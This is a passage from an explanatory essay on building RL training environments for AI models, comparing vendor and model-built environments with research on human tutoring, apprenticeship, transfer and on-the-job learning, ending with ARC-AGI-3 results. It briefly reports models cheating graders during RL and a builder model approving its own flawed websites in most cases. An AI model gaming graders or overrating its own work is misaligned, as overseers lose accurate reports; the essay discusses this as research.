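- about 56 years for 100,000

If Handshake and Micro1 contributed in proportion to their revenue, the work would take just over three years instead of 5.6. Mercor's experts also have other work, which would slow this down, but the industry is growing fast. So Patel's decade of grinding is possible only if models need tens of thousands of tasks per occupation and the workforce stops growing.

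Some of the work can't run in parallel, though. A vendor has to set the difficulty of tasks for a particular model, and can't know which tasks the next model will fail until that model exists. Fixing a grader also takes repeated rounds of running a model, finding out how it cheated and changing the grader.

The copied software stays useful longer than the tasks. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI bought hundreds of website replicas and that labs reuse such replicas to train later models. Three hundred would have cost about $6 million. Labs drop tasks once a model does well on them, so they need a steady supply of harder ones. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that vendors hurry to sell each product to as many customers as they can, because it loses value as models improve. Reselling costs them almost nothing, so several labs can share the cost of building an environment unless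 one pays extra for exclusive rights.

### Environments built by models

Models can already do much of the building, and the cost of running them is tiny compared with what people charge:

| System | What the models built | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Simulated databases with tools | About $1 per environment and $0.06 per scenario |
| *ClawEnvKit* | 1,040 environments for office-style agents | $80 in total, or about $0.08 each |
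| *WebAnything* | Copies of 84 real websites | $220.62 in total, or $2.63 each on average |
| *CrossEnv* | 51,566 candidate tasks from 100 environments | About 4,000 tokens per candidate |

The figures leave out a lot of the cost. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls its $2.63 a lower bound because it omits some model calls and the cost of running the system. *CrossEnv* (2026), which gets its many tasks by combining existing environments, counts only the cost of building the environments and omits the cost of turning each candidate into a finished task and checking it.

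Even so, paying a few dollars for a website instead of $20,000 would greatly reduce the budget if the copy were equally good. Xie and colleagues compared their copies of five sites with copies of the same sites that people had helped to build. Theirs looked more like the originals in 12 of 14 blind comparisons and tied in the other two. But they passed only 63.3% of the functional tests, against 76.7% for the others, and an agent can't learn to book a flight on a site where the booking button doesn't work.

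The models were also unreliable at checking their own work. The model that built each site approved its own result in 219 of 229 recorded cases, while a separate checking model found faults in 39. Some of these faults were repaired automatically, including those in a travel site's login, search and booking drafts. *LegoEnv* (2026) also uses a builder agent, but it accepts an environment only after the environment's grader passes a correctness check. It builds from reusable parts and revises them after failures, so later environments can avoid the same errors.

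Imperfect copies can still be useful. Xie and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate 5,856 recorded attempts from their sites, and its success rate rose by 9.9 points on one outside benchmark of web tasks and 13.3 on another. Because the model learned from demonstrations, it had no chance to exploit the graders. *CrossEnv* tested some of its graders and found that they did not give full marks when an agent skipped a required step, but a model in RL training may find less obvious ways to cheat. Generated environments are also often tidier than the real world, according to *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026).

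In the earlier example, where 90% of the $1,000 tasks were sound, free tasks would be the better buy only if at least about 64% of them were sound. Below that, the lab would waste more money on computation than it saved on writing. With thousands of free tasks per occupation, almost the whole budget would go to computation, and most of the remaining human work would be checking.

### Gradual help or a sudden jump?

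If models build environments well enough, they could train better models, which would build better environments. In 2025, Redwood Research's post *trust me bro just one more rl scale up* gave several reasons not to expect a sudden jump from this, besides the argument that better environments are already part of the trend:

- Labs that put more effort into environments take it away from other work that was probably almost as useful.
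- Long before models can build good environments alone, they can help people build mediocre ones, so the benefit arrives gradually.
- Labs can already afford good environments. At $1 billion, a lab could buy 10 million for $100 each or 100,000 for $10,000 each, and people usually build similar ones in batches.

The post's guess was that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environment. To replace them, a model would have to do day-long tasks reliably, which the post predicted would be possible in perhaps three years.

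By 2026, Redwood had raised its estimate of the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. Its main reasons were unexpectedly strong models, their success on huge software tasks, a coming increase in computation and better harnesses, rather than a sudden improvement in environments. It was also unsure whether building environments is among the tasks that models now do so well, because it isn't easy to check whether an environment is any good. The *WebAnything* results support that doubt, since the copies looked right far more often than they worked.

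### Skills that one company needs

The laboratory that wants a model to recognise macrophages on its own slides would have to pay the whole cost itself. At vendors' prices, a copy of its image viewer plus 100 tasks would cost $120,000, not including training.

Models could make the viewer for a few dollars, but the biologist would still have to say which dots are macrophages. At five minutes per slide, 100 slides would take her about eight hours and cost $925 at Mercor's average rate. That might be worth it for something she does every day for years, but not for a job that takes her an afternoon, such as the small, changing tasks Patel describes.

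Some company-specific skills do fit the budget. If 5,000 employees of a bank follow the same procedure, a $120,000 environment costs $24 per employee. Mercor is trying to sell to companies like this. According to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), Foody argues that "every job in the economy" will need its own reliable agent, and Mercor now offers to help businesses test and improve theirs. The bank still has to write its procedure down accurately enough for a grader to use, and pay again when the procedure changes.

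## What do human teaching and apprenticeship suggest?

A new bank clerk learns the procedure by sitting with colleagues and making some mistakes, without the bank building a training environment for each clerk. Patel thinks people generally learn jobs in roughly this way. If he is right, the need for so many environments comes from a weakness of today's models, not from the skills themselves. Bricken answered that we forget how much we have to show people.

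Employers certainly pay for teaching. In 2000, US organisations with 100 or more employees budgeted $54 billion for formal training. But a budget doesn't show whether the staff could have learned without it. Experiments are more useful here, and most of them report a measure called Cohen's d:

d = (mean score of one group − mean score of the other) ÷ standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.3 means the average member of the better group scores higher than about 62% of the other group, and a d of 0.8 means they score higher than about 79%.

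### A tutor and a wooden pyramid

In 1976, David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced "scaffolding" as a word for a tutor's support. They studied one tutor teaching 30 children, aged three to five, to build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks that joined with pegs and holes. A child had to assemble levels of different sizes and stack them from largest to smallest, which most young children can't do alone.

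The tutor got the child interested, limited the number of choices, kept the child working towards the goal, pointed out important features (such as two blocks that didn't fit), eased frustration and demonstrated steps. In a 2002 keynote, *The Why? What? When? and How? of Tutoring*, Wood recalled that mothers in his early studies often rested a hand over a block to hide it, so the child had less to think about.

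He also describes five levels of help:

1. general encouragement, such as "You have a go"
2. a specific suggestion, such as looking for the next biggest blocks
3. a suggestion together with pointing
4. a choice between two options
5. a demonstration of the next step

The tutor gives more help after a failure and less after a success. The help has to shrink because the child is meant to end up building the pyramid alone. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, regards this fading as part of the definition of scaffolding. He argues that if the support stays, the ability belongs to the person and the tool together. AI developers face the same distinction between a training scaffold, which they remove, and a harness, which stays.

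Teachers often connect scaffolding with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help from an adult or a more able child. Pea notes that two children who do equally well alone can have different zones, and that Vygotsky thought the level a child reached with help was the better guide for teaching. A model's pass rate measures only what it can do alone. Two models that both score zero on a task might perform very differently with one hint, and a trainer could use that difference to judge which is ready to learn the task.

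### The rule that didn't replicate

In 1978, David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton tested the rule of giving more help after failure. Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* says the experiment had only 32 children, eight for each of four teaching methods, and that the reported effects ranged from d = 3.25 to d = 5.69. Even the smallest effect would put the average child taught by the rule ahead of more than 99.9% of the children taught another way.

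In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds, having registered their plans in advance. Tutors either demonstrated, gave spoken instructions, alternated between the two, or followed the rule. They followed their instructions about as accurately as the tutors in 1978 had (68.9% against 70%). But when the children later worked alone, those taught by the rule did no better than the others.

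With eight children per group, chance can easily shift the effect size d by up to about 1 in either direction. With about 71 per group, that margin is roughly 0.33. The new experiment therefore rules out anything like the original effects, but it could miss a small benefit. Because every child got some kind of instruction, the result counts only against one rule for adjusting help. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says that scaffolding doesn't work as well as people believed, and that good timing is harder than a simple step-by-step plan suggests.

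Long before this, Wood thought it impossible to say in advance how long a tutor should let a particular learner struggle. He also accepted that closely adjusted tutoring is rare in daily life, and remarked that a species that could learn only under near-ideal tutoring would be too brittle. This partly supports Patel, because most children learn a great deal from adults who don't tutor this way, although they rarely learn without any adults around.

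The evidence for feedback on individual steps is better. In Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review of tutoring experiments, students with human tutors outscored students with no tutoring by 0.79 standard deviations. Computer tutors that responded to each step of a solution did almost as well, at 0.76, while those that responded only to the final answer averaged 0.31. The gap between the two kinds of program resembles the difference between a dense reward and an outcome reward, although the step-by-step programs also gave hints, which a score doesn't. Dividing the steps further didn't add to the benefit, as programs that did so averaged only 0.40.

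### Guided and unguided learning

In 2006, Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that beginners learn badly when teachers leave them to discover the main ideas. People can hold only a few new items in working memory. Searching for a solution uses most of that capacity and leaves a beginner little for noticing a method worth remembering, whereas a worked example removes the search. Critics replied that the three had treated pure discovery and carefully supported problem-based courses as the same thing.

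*Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) pooled 164 studies. It compared unassisted discovery with explicit teaching and, separately, assisted discovery with other kinds of instruction. In 2016, Ard Lazonder and Ruth Harmsen pooled 72 studies of inquiry in science and maths, where students investigate questions with more or less guidance. The table adds a fourth comparison, between setting a problem before teaching the method and teaching the method first.

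| First method | Second method | d in favour of the first | Share of the second group that the average learner in the first beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted discovery | Explicit teaching | −0.38 | 35% |
| Assisted discovery | Other instruction | +0.30 | 62% |
| Guided inquiry | Less guided inquiry | +0.50 | 69% |
| Problem first, then teaching | Teaching first | +0.36 | 64% |

Both sides of the dispute over explicit teaching can cite Alfieri and colleagues. *Yes, actually*, a commentary on the dispute, notes that people cite their article in support of explicit teaching, although the article answers yes to the question in its title. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because learners did badly when they explored alone and well when they explored with help. Alfieri and colleagues drew 940 comparisons from 164 studies, so many of the comparisons share a set of students or a teacher,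 and together they provide less evidence than 940 independent comparisons would.

How much guidance people need also depends on what they know. *Design and plan learning activities and/or programmes of study*, a teaching guide from Australian Catholic University, concludes that younger or less experienced learners gain most from specific guidance. But guidance can hinder people who already know the subject. In 2001, Slava Kalyuga and colleagues found that trade apprentices at first learned more from worked examples than from solving problems, but as they gained experience the advantage disappeared and then reversed. The usual explanation is that experts have to reconcile the instructions with a method they already have, which takes effort and teaches them nothing.

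A similar reversal seems plausible for models. A strong model might do worse after imitating a clumsy demonstration than after practising by itself. But the trip-planning experiment by Wu and colleagues doesn't support a simple version of this idea, because their largest model was the one that did best with partial credit throughout. Trainers have to test how much help suits a particular model.

### Learning from failure

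Patel told Bricken and Douglas that failing at a maths problem often teaches a person more than studying the maths in the abstract. Both replied that this works only with feedback. Patel said people give themselves feedback by noticing where they got stuck. Bricken remembered being lost in university proofs until a teaching assistant showed him where he had gone wrong.

*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this exchange, with 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore. One group got a table of the goals three footballers had scored in each of 20 seasons, and had to invent a formula for consistency. The students came up with about six ideas on average, but none of them found the standard deviation. Their teacher then compared their ideas and taught them the correct method. The other group learned the method first and practised it afterwards.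 On a test the next day, the group that had tried to invent a formula first did better on understanding and on a related topic they hadn't been taught, and did no worse at calculation.

The experiment assigned whole classes rather than individual students, so the classes may have differed to begin with. Kapur and Roll also report a 2021 meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur, which covers 166 comparisons and over 12,000 participants. The 0.36 in the table comes from this meta-analysis and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.51. It measures understanding and transfer, and failing first gave no advantage in routine procedures. Lessons that followed the design principles closely did best, with d up to 0.58. Kapur developed the method, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

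So Patel is right that people can learn from an attempt that never succeeds. A model trained by GRPO on pass/fail scores can't do this when every attempt in the group fails. But Bricken and Douglas are right about feedback. The students could see for themselves that a formula was bad when it ranked the players in an obviously wrong way, and a teacher later showed them a good one.

They also had a purpose-built exercise. The designers gave the three players the same average and the same range, so that the simplest formulas couldn't separate them. Kapur and Roll say that a task like this often takes two or three rounds of revision, and they suggest using the method for only three to five key ideas in a semester. The method is therefore a poor example of people learning a skill with no special preparation.

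Cai and colleagues used a similar order. Their models first attempted the maths problems, then trained on worked solutions to the hard ones. But the models imitated each solution, and the training did not require them to compare it with their own failed attempts, which was a central part of the classroom lesson.

### Practising one part at a time

Dividing a task into parts doesn't always help people. It depends on how the parts fit together.

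Some tasks consist of consecutive stages, such as the approach and touchdown when landing a plane. In a 1985 review, Dennis Wightman and Gavan Lintern concluded that practising such stages separately can work well. Separate practice works worse for tasks that require people to do several things at once, such as steering while watching the instruments and talking on the radio, because much of the skill lies in dividing attention between the parts, which people don't practise when they do each part alone.

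Trainers can also keep the whole task and make it easier. Goettl and Shute (1996) describe a 1962 experiment in which undergraduates followed a moving target using controls that responded simply at first and in a more complex way later. The easy practice helped, but less than the same amount of practice on the hard version would have.

The pooled results of 37 transfer studies show the same split between parts done in succession and parts done simultaneously. They also show that gradually increasing the difficulty helped when the increases depended on the learner's progress, but not when they came in fixed steps. Experienced learners gained less, or lost more, from both kinds of simplification.

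The ten-step office job described earlier is a sequence of stages, so this research gives some support to practising step seven alone. A customer-service agent, however, has to follow the conversation, search the records and keep to the refund policy all at once. Separate environments for talking, searching and applying rules might leave out the hardest part, which is doing all three together. Models don't have human working memory, so the reason for this difficulty may not apply to them. Trainers could easily check by training a model on the parts and then testing it on the whole task.

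### A curriculum that nobody wrote down

In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger describe learning through real work in several trades, including tailoring in Liberia. A tailor's apprentice there first sewed on buttons and hemmed cuffs, then sewed garments together, and learned to cut the cloth last. Apprentices also made simple things such as hats and children's underwear before suits.

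This order reverses the order of production. Apprentices learn how the pieces should fit by handling finished garments, then learn why the tailor cut them that way by sewing them together. Their early mistakes also waste less cloth, because they can unpick a bad hem but can't undo a bad cut. Trainers do something similar when they start a model's attempts near the goal.

Lave and Wenger call beginners' work "legitimate peripheral participation". It is "legitimate" because the workshop accepts the apprentice as a member, and "peripheral" because the apprentice does only small parts of the job at first. They saw little formal teaching, and in their account people learn mainly from the work that others let them do and from what they see around them. They call this a "learning curriculum", as distinct from a teaching curriculum that instructors set out in advance.

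The tailors' sequence could develop without a theory of learning. A master who wants to save cloth will keep beginners away from the scissors, and the workshop always has buttons to sew on. Generations of masters could also keep whatever seemed to work. The apprentices therefore had easy tasks, a sensible order, demonstrations and feedback. Without such a workshop, a trainer would have to provide all of these for a model.

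A workplace can supply a bad curriculum just as naturally. Lave and Wenger also discuss butchers in American supermarkets. Some stores kept trainees at the wrapping machine because they were useful there, which saved money in the short run. But the trainees couldn't see the experienced cutters from there, so they learned less.

These accounts of apprenticeship describe a few trades, without comparison groups or effect sizes. They show that people can learn complicated work with little formal teaching, but not that the apprentices learned faster than they would have in a good school. John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon argued in 1996 that many skills are easier to learn outside the full setting where they are used. For example, a future tax accountant can study the tax code without a client present and learn to deal with clients separately.

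Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman proposed in 1989 that schools should borrow from apprenticeship. An expert demonstrates the whole task, coaches the learner through it and gradually gives less help. The teacher also has to think aloud, because a pupil can't see how a good reader works out a difficult paragraph in the way a tailor's apprentice can watch the master's hands. Collins and colleagues also wanted pupils to get a picture of the whole job before practising its details, and to meet harder and more varied tasks over time.

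Reciprocal teaching is a way of improving reading. The teacher shows pupils how to question, summarise, clarify and predict while reading a text. Then the pupils take turns leading the discussion, and the teacher says less and less. Barak Rosenshine and Carla Meister reviewed 16 studies of the method in 1994. The median effect size was 0.88 on tests that the experimenters had written and 0.32 on standardised tests. The gap suggests that testing a model on tasks from the same pipeline as its training tasks could overstate how well its skills transfer to other tasks.

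### How far human skills transfer

In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had a handful of adults practise estimating the areas of paper rectangles. The adults got much better at it, but improved less on other shapes and sizes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task carries over to another to the extent that the two share elements. This was evidence against the belief, common in schools at the time, that studying Latin or geometry trains the mind in general.

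Researchers kept disagreeing about transfer for the next century, partly because they were comparing different things. In 2002, Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed sorting the experiments by what people had learned (a specific procedure or a general principle, for instance) and by how the new situation differed in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and format. A clerk who learns pivot tables in a course and makes one for a manager six months later is working in the same subject, but the place, time, purpose and social setting have changed. Tests of language models mostly vary the subject or the software, and rarely the purpose or the people involved.

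Learning one skill usually does little to improve performance in distant subjects. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled 24 studies of chess lessons, covering 2,788 pupils who took them and 2,433 who didn't. The chess players gained about a third of a standard deviation in maths, reading and other thinking skills. But hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so attention and excitement could explain the difference. Their 2020 meta-analysis of music training covered 54 studies and 6,984 children. The average benefit for thinking and school subjects was small, and it disappeared in studies that assigned children at random and gave the others a different activity.

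People transfer skills better between similar tasks. Practice at some spatial tasks also improves people's performance on spatial tasks they haven't practised. In work published in 1989, Mark Singley and John Anderson taught people several text editors one after another. People learned the later editors faster, and the more steps two editors had in common, the more time they saved. Even editors that looked very different could share many steps.

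Education researchers often measure transfer by the learning time it saves:

savings = (time to learn without earlier practice − time to learn with it) ÷ time to learn without earlier practice

Suppose a bookkeeper who has never used accounting software needs ten hours to learn a new package, while one who knows another package needs four. Knowing the other package cuts learning time by 60%. But if both took a test on the first morning, before learning the new package, both might fail, and the test would show no transfer.

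The experiments on broad training described earlier tested models with no training in the new setting, as on that first morning. They therefore didn't test one part of Amodei's prediction, that later skills should need less training. A developer could test it by giving only one of two models broad practice, then training both in the same new environment and counting how many attempts each needs to reach a 60% pass rate.

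### Photoshop and homework

The text-editor experiments suggest why Bricken's Photoshop example is weaker than it first seems. A newcomer would surely want to watch somebody edit a photo, as he says, but they already know about files, menus, selecting, undoing and what a good photo looks like. The video only has to show where things are and explain a few new ideas, such as layers. One or two demonstrations may be enough, and whoever recorded them probably did so for a general audience.

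So the example shows that people benefit from demonstrations, but it is little evidence of how many a complete beginner would need. Patel responded that companies surely give models as many demonstrations for every task. The spreadsheet and web agents described earlier are evidence for this, since they learned from thousands of tasks or recordings.

Bricken's other example was homework broken into small parts. VanLehn's review supports the idea that students learn more when they get help with individual steps. But a textbook author writes the questions once for many students, and no school has separate exercises for each employer its students might work for. Homework is evidence that broad skills such as algebra need a curriculum, but not that a particular bank's reporting format needs one.

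### What a new employee already knows

A new clerk has had years of preparation. Thirteen years of school at about 1,000 hours a year comes to 13,000 hours, and people also learn a lot outside school, starting in infancy. *How Children Learn* describes an experiment in which infants of 5 to 12 weeks sucked on a pacifier connected to a film projector's lens and quickly learned to control the lens by sucking at a certain rate. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) concludes that very young children take an active part in their own intellectual development. People presumably also inherit a good deal from evolution, including a body that works in the world and an interest in other people.

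It therefore makes more sense to compare a clerk's first month with a model's training after pre-training than with its whole training. Even then, a person seems to need far fewer examples to learn a new office procedure, although the model has seen more than 100,000 times as much text. Somebody who heard or read 30,000 words a day until the age of 18 would have met about 200 million words, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. Prior knowledge explains part of the gap, but anyone who thinks it explains the whole gap has to identify what a person knows that a model doesn't.

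### Feedback in words

Bricken counted weekly meetings with a manager as a form of dense reward, but a manager's comments convey more information than a score.

Information theory gives a rough way to compare a pass/fail result with a manager's comment. The answer to a yes/no question with even odds provides one bit. If a task has a 2% pass rate, each pass/fail result provides only about 0.14 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always "fail". If a manager says the mistake was in step four of ten, and all ten steps were equally likely, the comment provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. At least 24 pass/fail results would be needed to provide as much information, and they might never identify the step. The manager can also say what to do instead.

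Good tutors can give a lot of this feedback without taking over. *Tutoring* analyses recorded sessions in which students learned the programming language LISP. The tutors confirmed good steps, pointed out errors and offered guidance, but let the students do as much of the work as possible.

Learners have to do their part too. Wood reports that children who know less and struggle more are, on average, less likely to ask for help when they need it and less able to use it. Some models have the same weakness, like the ones Song and colleagues trained, which got no better at asking the user for a missing tool. A company that lets a model learn beside its staff can't assume it will ask the questions a good trainee would ask. (Some models can improve from spoken or written comments, but ordinary GRPO training uses only the score.)

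### Who pays for the lessons

Human teaching is expensive because every person has to learn separately. Suppose each apprentice needs 200 hours of an expert's time. A thousand apprentices then need 200,000 hours. A model might need fifty times as much teaching as one apprentice, or 10,000 hours, and every copy of it would then have the skill. In general, teaching the model takes less expert time if

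k < N

where k is how many times more teaching the model needs and N is the number of people who would otherwise have to learn the skill.

This supports Patel's remark that companies should be more willing to pay to teach models than to teach people. It also means a model that learns poorly can still be a good investment. When N is 1, as with the biologist's slides, the advantage disappears and the model costs fifty times as much to teach as a technician.

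### Which inferences survive

People learn jobs with help from others. Beginners who explore alone learn less than those who get help, and even an informal apprenticeship supplies easy tasks, demonstrations and correction. But this help rarely has to be designed for one skill at one employer, because colleagues can provide it while they do their own work.

Human teaching is partly a response to limited memory, wandering attention and the cost of an expert's time. Models have different limits, so people's need for teaching doesn't show that models need handmade lessons. A generator or another model may be able to provide what a tutor provides. The difference in limits also means that the weak results for chess and music don't put an upper limit on what a model can gain from varied environments.

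Thorndike and Woodworth's idea about shared elements applies better to AI models, at least as a guess about where to expect transfer. It fits the agents that handled some new tools but failed when two familiar steps switched order. A developer who wants broad transfer should therefore pay more attention to the procedures in an environment than to its subject or appearance.

The comparison with the bank clerk also depends on how many attempts each learner needs. The bank already has an environment (its files and software), tasks (the day's applications) and a grader (a supervisor). The clerk can learn there because twenty or thirty supervised attempts may be enough. The model that learned the Manufactoria puzzles made about 346,000 attempts during its long plateau alone. At 40 applications a day and 250 working days a year, that many attempts would take the clerk almost 35 years. A learner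 that needs so much practice can't get it from live work, so somebody has to build a copy of the bank where mistakes do no harm.

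## Can a model learn a new skill on the job instead?

If a model could learn from as few attempts as the bank clerk, it could practise on live work, but it would also need somewhere to keep what it learned. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in agents as using attempts and feedback to update the model's weights, a store outside the weights, or both.

A developer can let a model learn on the job in four main ways. The developer can include records of earlier work in the model's input, or have the model write notes and look them up later. They can also update the model's weights, using either corrections given in words or RL on the results of the work.

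### Earlier work in the input

In-context learning takes effect as soon as the model reads the instructions or examples, but it lasts only while that text is in the model's input.

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) measured how much a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model could learn this way. They used 109 tasks from four benchmarks: 22 bugs in one Python library, 21 file-handling jobs in a set of simulated apps, 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to one financial database. In each setting, the model worked through the tasks in a random order, making 16 attempts at a time. The score counted only the first 16 attempts at each task, which the model made before getting any feedback on that task, so any rise had to come from learning on earlier tasks.

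The program put records of earlier attempts and their feedback into the model's input. The best version kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records when the allotted space was full. It raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%.

In one run, the last laboratory task was to measure a substance's temperature and put the substance in the correct box. All 16 attempts succeeded. In the attempt that Mirtaheri and colleagues describe, the model looked around two rooms, picked up the thermometer, measured −5°C and finished in 12 turns. Without the records, the model kept surveying the same rooms and ran out of turns.

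About twenty earlier tasks were enough for this, which is close to what the clerk might need. But the clerk gets one try at each loan application, while the program could pick a success from 16 tries. On a task with a 15% pass rate, at least one of 16 tries succeeds 93% of the time, so the model got good examples to copy far more often than it would at work.

The records also led the model to increasingly submit a corrected database query without running any query first, and success on the database rose only from 28.5% to 32.7%.

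### Notes and skill files

The input has limited space, but a store of notes can be much larger, because the model retrieves only the notes it needs. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested such a store on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the store, so they have an interest in the result. It works like this:

1. The agent talks to a simulated customer. It can search about 700 policy documents and its own notes.
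2. After the conversation, a program reports whether the agent left the bank's database in the right state. In one version of the experiment, a failed agent also receives the correct sequence of actions.
3. The agent writes a rule saying what to do in a given situation. If it failed and received no correction, it may only write down what to avoid.
4. In later conversations, the agent can search for the rule by describing the problem.

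The verdict alone raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With corrections, the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

However, the agent attempted every task four times, so a correction after the first conversation contained the solution to the second. The experiment shows that an agent can store a solution and find it again, but not that a note about one customer's problem helps with a different problem. Even with the right answers written down, Mistral Large never solved 62 of the 84 tasks it had failed to solve without notes.

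A skill file is a more organised kind of note. *Two Birds with One Stone* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a name, a short description, instructions, and optional extras such as scripts or figures. The agent first reads only the names and descriptions, then loads the full text of the files it chooses. When Luo and colleagues improved the search for the right file, task success rose less than search accuracy, because the model didn't always use a good file well.

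### Corrections in words

A model can also learn from a correction by changing its weights, so it doesn't have to reread the correction each time. In a method called SDPO, the model first attempts a task. A second version of the model, the "teacher", then gets the same task with the feedback or a successful attempt. Training moves the first version's probability for each next token towards the teacher's. For example, if the feedback raises the teacher's probability of checking a date from 10% to 60%, training makes the model more likely to check the date even without the feedback.

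Mirtaheri and colleagues tested SDPO on the same 109 tasks, and average success fell from 28.8% to 27.1%. In the simulated apps, it fell from 57.7% to 44.8%. They suggest that the teacher may skip exploration because it has extra information, and the model then learns to skip it too, even though it lacks that information.

This is weak evidence about learning from a good manager. The feedback was often little more than the number of tests passed, and whenever one of the 16 attempts succeeded, the teacher received that attempt instead of the feedback.

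Another problem is that users rarely say how widely their comments apply. If a user replies "shorter, please", they may mean this email, all emails to this client or everything the model writes. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) therefore divides learning from users into two problems, finding what to change and finding when the change should apply. A comment in the model's input affects only that conversation, but a careless weight update based on it could also shorten the model's legal summaries.

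### RL on the results of real work

The model can also keep training by RL after release, with the outcome of each job as the reward. Mirtaheri and colleagues used a version of GRPO and kept the updated weights from one task to the next. The success rate rose from 28.8% to 37.0%, and 19 of the 20 runs improved.

| Setting | No learning | Records in the input | SDPO | GRPO | Records and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
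| Python library | 13.4% | 33.4% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 37.6% |
| Simulated apps | 57.7% | 78.2% | 44.8% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% |
| Financial database | 28.5% | 32.7% | 27.8% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 49.4% | 27.1% | 37.0% | 51.6% |

GRPO did slightly better than the records on the database, which had twice as many tasks as the other settings, so it may need more practice before it works well. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fallah and others in which weight updates beat in-context learning at following instructions in an adversarial setting.

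But GRPO needs several attempts at each task, and a bank can't send one customer 16 different replies. To use GRPO, it would have to build a training environment with a copy of its systems and a simulated customer. Other RL algorithms can learn from a single attempt at each task by comparing its score with a predicted one, but they need enough experience to make useful predictions.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

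Unlike those four settings, the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model learns without any instructions. It has 135 turn-based games in which the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People who had never seen the games solved all of them, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each completed level it is

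(human actions ÷ model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person therefore gets 1%. One that finished every level with 26% more actions than the person would get about 63%, so the score isn't the share of games solved.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder reported that the best score among leading models was 0.37%. The benchmark's technical report, revised in April, gave a best score of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. These models often noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, or mistook a game for another one they knew.

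The record then rose to 7.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and to 30.2% with Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra on another harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

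OpenAI had already complained that the standard harness disadvantaged GPT-5.6 Sol. With retained reasoning and compression, the model scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI claims only a tripling in the title of *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so it may have compared scores on a different set of games.

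With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort on the standard harness. Remembering its earlier work helped it more than extra reasoning at each step. But this memory lasts only for the game. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can pick up a skill in one session, so a model could score 100% and still have to relearn the skill the next day.

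A harness can also contain the knowledge a model is supposed to learn. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), from the agent-software company Agno, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This shows that one model can make good use of another's notes, but the manuals covered the same public games, so the test was closer to following a walkthrough than to learning a new skill.

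Some of the rise on the standard harness may come from practice on similar games. Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the benchmark's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's score with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where it improved much less over its predecessor. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

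ARC Prize credits stronger reasoning for the gain, which Anthropic hasn't explained. Stronger reasoning and training on similar games could both have contributed. Astra came out later still, so its 62.7% may also partly reflect such training, although that can't easily explain why the score depends so much on memory.

### One laboratory's slides

Patel wants a model that can learn even a small local task, such as the biologist's macrophage slides, from comments or its own experience.

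| Method | What the biologist supplies | How long it lasts | Who can share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the input | Instructions and labelled slides | While they remain in the input | Any suitable model that gets the same input |
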